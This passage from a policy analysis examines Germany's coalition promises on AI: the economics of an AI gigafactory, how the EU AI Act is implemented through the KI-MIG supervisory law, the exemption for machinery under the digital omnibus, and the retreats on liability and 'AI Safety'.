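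These figures come from the seller and describe a centre with perhaps a tenth of the GPUs planned for a gigafactory. Bernhard also reported that customers mainly want the Blackwell chips, while Telekom finds its other class of cards harder to sell. Demand therefore depends on the hardware, and a site that takes years to build may open with chips that customers no longer prefer. According to Abolhassan, medium-sized companies, whose data Merz regards as Germany's great advantage, need advice before they can use the machines at all.

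Deloitte expects German demand for AI computing to triple between 2025 and 2030, to 4.8 gigawatts, while a KIRA study puts it at 4.2 gigawatts as early as 2028. The government cites both but notes that forecasts like Deloitte's come without detailed assumptions, and it concedes that future demand is unclear. The Munich centre can also be used to argue against the subsidy. If a company can fill a €1 billion centre and then expand it in response to orders, the market may be able to add capacity in steps as demand grows, without one very large bet.

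German electricity prices, including grid fees, are in the top third internationally. The government continues to subsidise grid costs and is lobbying in Brussels to have data centres included in a scheme that compensates heavy users for carbon costs. Yet both Höttges and Abolhassan said that power was not what held them back, and a rough calculation supports them. If a gigafactory costs €6 billion and its owners write it off over five years, every ten percentage points of unused capacity waste €120 million a year. Running around the clock at 256 megawatts, the site would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. A price disadvantage of five cents per kilowatt-hour would therefore cost roughly €112 million a year, compared with €600 million if half the capacity went unused. Electricity prices matter more when companies choose between countries, since a customer who only wants to train a model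 can do it in Scandinavia.

The argument about independence depends on what Germany wants to be independent of. American cloud companies have to obey American law even when their servers are in Frankfurt. A gigafactory owned and run by Europeans would reduce exposure to that law, and customers could keep sensitive industrial data with an operator subject only to European rules. This would also benefit research institutes and security authorities.

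An AI gigafactory would not end the dependence on American chips. The Munich data centre runs on Nvidia's B200 and is adding the newer B300. The federal government says that all existing and planned AI data centres in Germany rely on hardware from outside Europe, and that European suppliers can hardly compete with the near-monopolies. It therefore asks only that at least some of the chips in the gigafactories come from a European designer. Installed processors keep working if relations with Washington deteriorate, whereas a foreign cloud provider can cut off access overnight. But owners have to replace AI chips every few years to remain competitive, and a large part of the €6 billion to €10 billion would go to the supplier on which Europe already depends.

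## Applying the EU AI Act, and what was promised on liability and safety

CDU, CSU and SPD could do more on their own about the EU AI Act than about a gigafactory, because national authorities enforce most of it. They cannot rewrite the Act because it is an EU regulation that applies directly in Germany. It bans a few uses of AI, such as building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and requires transparency for others, such as labels on deepfakes. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in staff management, critical infrastructure, education and policing.

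Member states must enforce the AI Act. According to the digital ministry's draft law (BMDS, 2025), each state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply, and at least one notifying authority, which authorises the bodies that certify them, by 2 August 2025. States also set the rules on fines, within EU ceilings that reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices. They must set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, as the law firm Noerr explained in *The role of artificial intelligence in the 21st legislative period* (2025).

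### What changed between the draft and the agreement

The negotiators' working group on digital policy (Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3, 2025) dated its draft 22 March 2025, eighteen days before the party leaders presented the agreement. The group itself put the unsettled wording in square brackets.

| Subject | Draft of 22 March | Final agreement (lines 2268–2277) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act itself | [Revise it, or at least develop it further as it is specified; reduce burdens on business] | "Work towards" reducing burdens as it is specified |
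| EU digital laws in general | No such sentence | "Will adapt" them in view of rapid development |
| Application in Germany | Innovation-friendly, little bureaucracy, no fragmented market surveillance | Unchanged |
| Service desk for companies | Provide one | Unchanged |
| Civil society and unions | Ensure appropriate involvement | Unchanged |
| Liability | [Support an EU directive on AI liability] | Examine whether and how EU liability rules need to change |
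| AI Safety | Support it in developing key technologies | Unchanged |

"Specifying" the Act means writing the technical standards, guidelines and further legal acts that turn its general duties into instructions a company can follow. Much can change at this stage without an amendment to the Act, including how much documentation a small supplier has to keep.

The controversial demand to change the Act as a whole no longer appeared in the agreement, as Noerr pointed out two days after the presentation. But CDU, CSU and SPD had added a promise to adapt European digital laws because of the dynamic development "in this area" (2271–2272). The promise directly follows the sentence on applying the AI Act, so "this area" almost certainly means AI, and the Act is the EU's main law on AI. The parties therefore replaced an explicit demand with a vaguer one that covers more laws. Merz could cite the agreement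 when he later campaigned for changes to the Act.

The promise in the new sentence is also too strong, because the Commission proposes changes to EU law, but the European Parliament and member state governments decide on them.

### A law almost a year late

Much of the plan for supervising AI already existed when Merz took office. At the end of the previous parliamentary term, the economics and justice ministries had submitted a bill under which existing product authorities would supervise AI in their own fields and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, would cover the rest.

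The new government had less than three months to meet the deadline of 2 August 2025 and missed it. The digital ministry's draft followed in September. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. It reached the Bundestag in March as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), number 21/4594. The early election is a fair excuse for missing the deadline but a poor one for the later delay, because much of the earlier bill survived.

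The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report of 10 June, records the parties' positions on the bill. The CDU/CSU argued that it used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The SPD stressed the coalition's additions in committee, including an earlier review of the new authorities. The far-right AfD said the bill would create a bloated bureaucracy costing €49 million a year. The Greens considered the supervision too weak, under-resourced and not truly independent. The Left welcomed the overdue supervisory structures but doubted the independence of one of them, and abstained.

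The Bundestag passed the bill the next evening with the coalition's votes. The Left, which had previously abstained, voted against it along with the AfD and the Greens, as heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reported.

The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, also had to agree. In March 2025, the working group had listed undivided market surveillance among the measures that needed the Bundesrat's consent. In the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the states asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products as well, a job that otherwise falls largely to state authorities. They had a financial reason, since Germany's National Norm Control Council put the annual cost of the law at €33.1 million for the states and €15.9 million for the federal government. The AfD's figure is the sum of the two.

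The coalition did not grant the request. The Bundesrat still approved the law on 10 July, after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed, according to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). The law was published on 28 July and took effect the next day, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). That was four days before the general starting date in the original AI Act.

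### Who supervises what

The core of the law is the KI-MIG, the act on market surveillance and innovation support for AI. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the act names another body, which it often does.

| AI systems | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| In products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices | The authorities that already check those products |
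| Directly tied to regulated financial business | BaFin, the financial regulator, or another financial supervisor |
| Used by public bodies of the states | Authorities under state law |
| Used by media companies for journalism or advertising | Authorities under state law |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, except for state bodies |
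| Used by federal tax authorities | The Bundesnetzagentur, which needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the rules |
| Most others, including staff management, critical infrastructure and education | The Bundesnetzagentur |

The AfD counted six federal authorities and one in each of the 16 states. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls the arrangement "hybrid" and argues that companies keep the contacts they know. This is an advantage for a bank or a lift manufacturer, because a single AI authority would first have had to learn about their industries. For private companies, then, the coalition largely kept its promise not to fragment supervision.

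The coalition did not keep this promise for the public sector. Two states can buy the same software for their schools and receive different assessments of it. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the legal certainty and the central role of the Bundesnetzagentur, but heise online reported that the association also warned of differing assessments of identical systems. KI Bundesverband (2026) had criticised the split of responsibility among the states in February. The coalition's response is a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur and a joint committee of federal and state authorities. The centre gives expert help on request and works towards uniform answers to legal questions, while the committee discusses actual cases but cannot make binding decisions. States may also hand their powers to the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal government could not easily have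 gone further, because the constitution limits its control over state administrations.

### Supervising the state's own AI

The arrangement is weakest where the state itself uses AI. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it must seek the finance ministry's agreement before acting. It can set a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, the ministry becomes responsible for the case. The ministry can therefore take over any case against its own tax offices by withholding agreement. Such cases are plausible because the coalition agreement promises more AI in the tax administration.

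The EU requires an especially independent supervisor for AI used in policing. The data protection authorities had asked for the role, but the coalition created the chamber instead. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, and they may neither seek nor accept instructions. The Left doubted that people who also run an ordinary federal agency meet the Act's requirements, and the Greens wanted a separate independent body. The rule against instructions is clear, but whether it works will depend on how the members handle a dispute with the interior ministry. The chamber's first annual report to the Bundestag is not due until 31 March 2027.

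The chamber's reach is limited. Most German police officers work for the states, and authorities under state law oversee the states' use of AI. The chamber supervises AI systems, but it may not check whether the police met the AI Act's conditions for ordering remote biometric identification in an individual case, which is for others to review. For people worried about the biometric searches in the coalition agreement, the review of individual cases matters at least as much as the supervision of systems.

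The Bundesnetzagentur keeps a new, non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, as the AI Act requires. AlgorithmWatch and the Greens had wanted a mandatory public register of the AI that authorities use, but the coalition rejected it.

### Help for companies, fines and a say for outsiders

The Bundesnetzagentur runs the promised AI Service Desk, which offers guidance for small companies, an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level, and help with AI training. The Bundestag also wants the agency to measure how useful its advice is, within the available budget.

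The Bundesnetzagentur still had to set up a sandbox when the KI-MIG took effect. KI Bundesverband regards sandboxes as the main chance for small firms, which have no legal departments, to test a system lawfully under real conditions, including with personal data. In April 2025 Noerr expected Germany to set up more than the one sandbox that the EU requires. The Bundestag left room for this by requiring "at least one", but the agency has announced only one. That meets the legal requirement but is a modest result for parties that had presented sandboxes as special support for small companies and start-ups.

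The KI-MIG adds little to the maximum fines set by the EU. According to heise online, it provides for penalties of up to €50,000 for breaching the duties to cooperate and provide information. A large company might find it cheaper to pay this than to hand over incriminating documents, although the far higher EU fines for supplying false information still apply.

The KI-MIG repeats almost word for word the coalition's promise to involve civil society and unions. The coordination centre must ensure that both take part appropriately, transparently and regularly, together with business, researchers and the states. The Bundestag's digital committee is to consult outside experts every six months, in place of the independent advisory board that the Greens and others had wanted. The resolution setting this up mentions civil society, business, researchers and public authorities, but not unions.

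The KI-MIG mostly distributes tasks and imposes few duties on companies beyond those in the AI Act, in line with the parties' promise of "innovation-friendly" implementation with little bureaucracy. The cost falls mainly on the state, including 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur by the AfD's account. The Greens thought the resources too small, so the opposition parties criticised the law for opposite reasons. The government must review the authorities' work within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. A fuller review, which must include asking companies whether the system is practical, is due by July 2029, after the next regular election.

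### Merz and the exemption for machines

The coalition wanted to lighten the Act itself, but that required a change in EU law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws that included the AI Act. The package would postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

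Merz concentrated on industrial AI, and his government pushed in Brussels for the exemption for machines. Machinery had been on the list of products whose high-risk AI must meet the Act's requirements directly. According to the committee report of 10 June, the omnibus moves it to a second list, which already includes cars and aircraft, where the requirements come through the laws on those products. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

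Member state governments had approved these changes in principle by the time of the report, and the EU planned to complete them before 2 August 2026. The Bundestag adjusted the KI-MIG to the new rules in advance, so that the coordination centre can also help the authorities that inspect machines. The omnibus also widens the scope for testing high-risk AI in products under real conditions before they are sold.

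Manufacturers have a good argument for the exemption, because adding a second set of requirements to machinery law can double the paperwork for a robot arm without making it any safer. There is also a practical case for postponement, because companies struggle to comply with duties before the technical standards for them exist.

One objection to the exemption is that the new requirements for machines cover only health and safety, whereas the AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights. This matters more for a system that watches the people beside it than for a robot arm. But AI that allocates work or rates employees remains high-risk under a separate part of the Act, even in a factory. The exemption is therefore narrower than Merz's talk of freedom for industrial AI suggests. If the Commission is late with its requirements, however, machines will for a time have no specific rules for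 high-risk AI beyond those already in machinery law.

The high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore leaves more systems permanently exempt. The Left demanded that the government resist any postponement or weakening of the rules in Brussels, and the Greens wanted at least the rules for security authorities left unchanged. For machines, the government instead asked for looser rules and was on course to get them.

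### Liability and "AI Safety"

The parties retreated furthest on liability. The working group's draft supported an EU directive that would have made it easier for people to claim compensation when AI harms them. The Commission had proposed such a directive in 2022, but in February 2025, weeks before the draft, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Supporting a directive would therefore have meant asking the Commission to change its mind. The KI-MIG does not cover liability. It deals with authorities, support for innovation and fines, which go to the state and not to the people harmed. Injured people have to rely on general liability law and on the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

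The German text uses the English term "AI Safety" without defining it. Noerr translated it as "AI security", which usually means protection against attackers, whereas "safety" is broader and includes harm that a system causes by itself. The parties attached the term to a sentence on sustainability in key technologies. The working group's table of measures that would cost money has rows for sandboxes and sustainability but none for AI safety. The promise therefore had no institution or budget from the beginning, and almost any research grant could count as fulfilling it.

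The KI-MIG contributes to safety because authorities can now act against dangerous AI products, but it does little about the most advanced general-purpose models. The committee listed the parts of the AI Act that German authorities are to enforce, and left out the chapter on those models because the Commission supervises their developers. A federal institute to test such models would need a separate decision and its own money.

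On 29 October 2026, the Greens called on the government to strengthen state oversight of powerful and increasingly autonomous AI and to press for binding safety requirements, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). An opposition motion is weak evidence of what a government has failed to do, but this one does show that, eighteen months after the coalition agreement, the Greens did not regard its two words on safety as settled policy.
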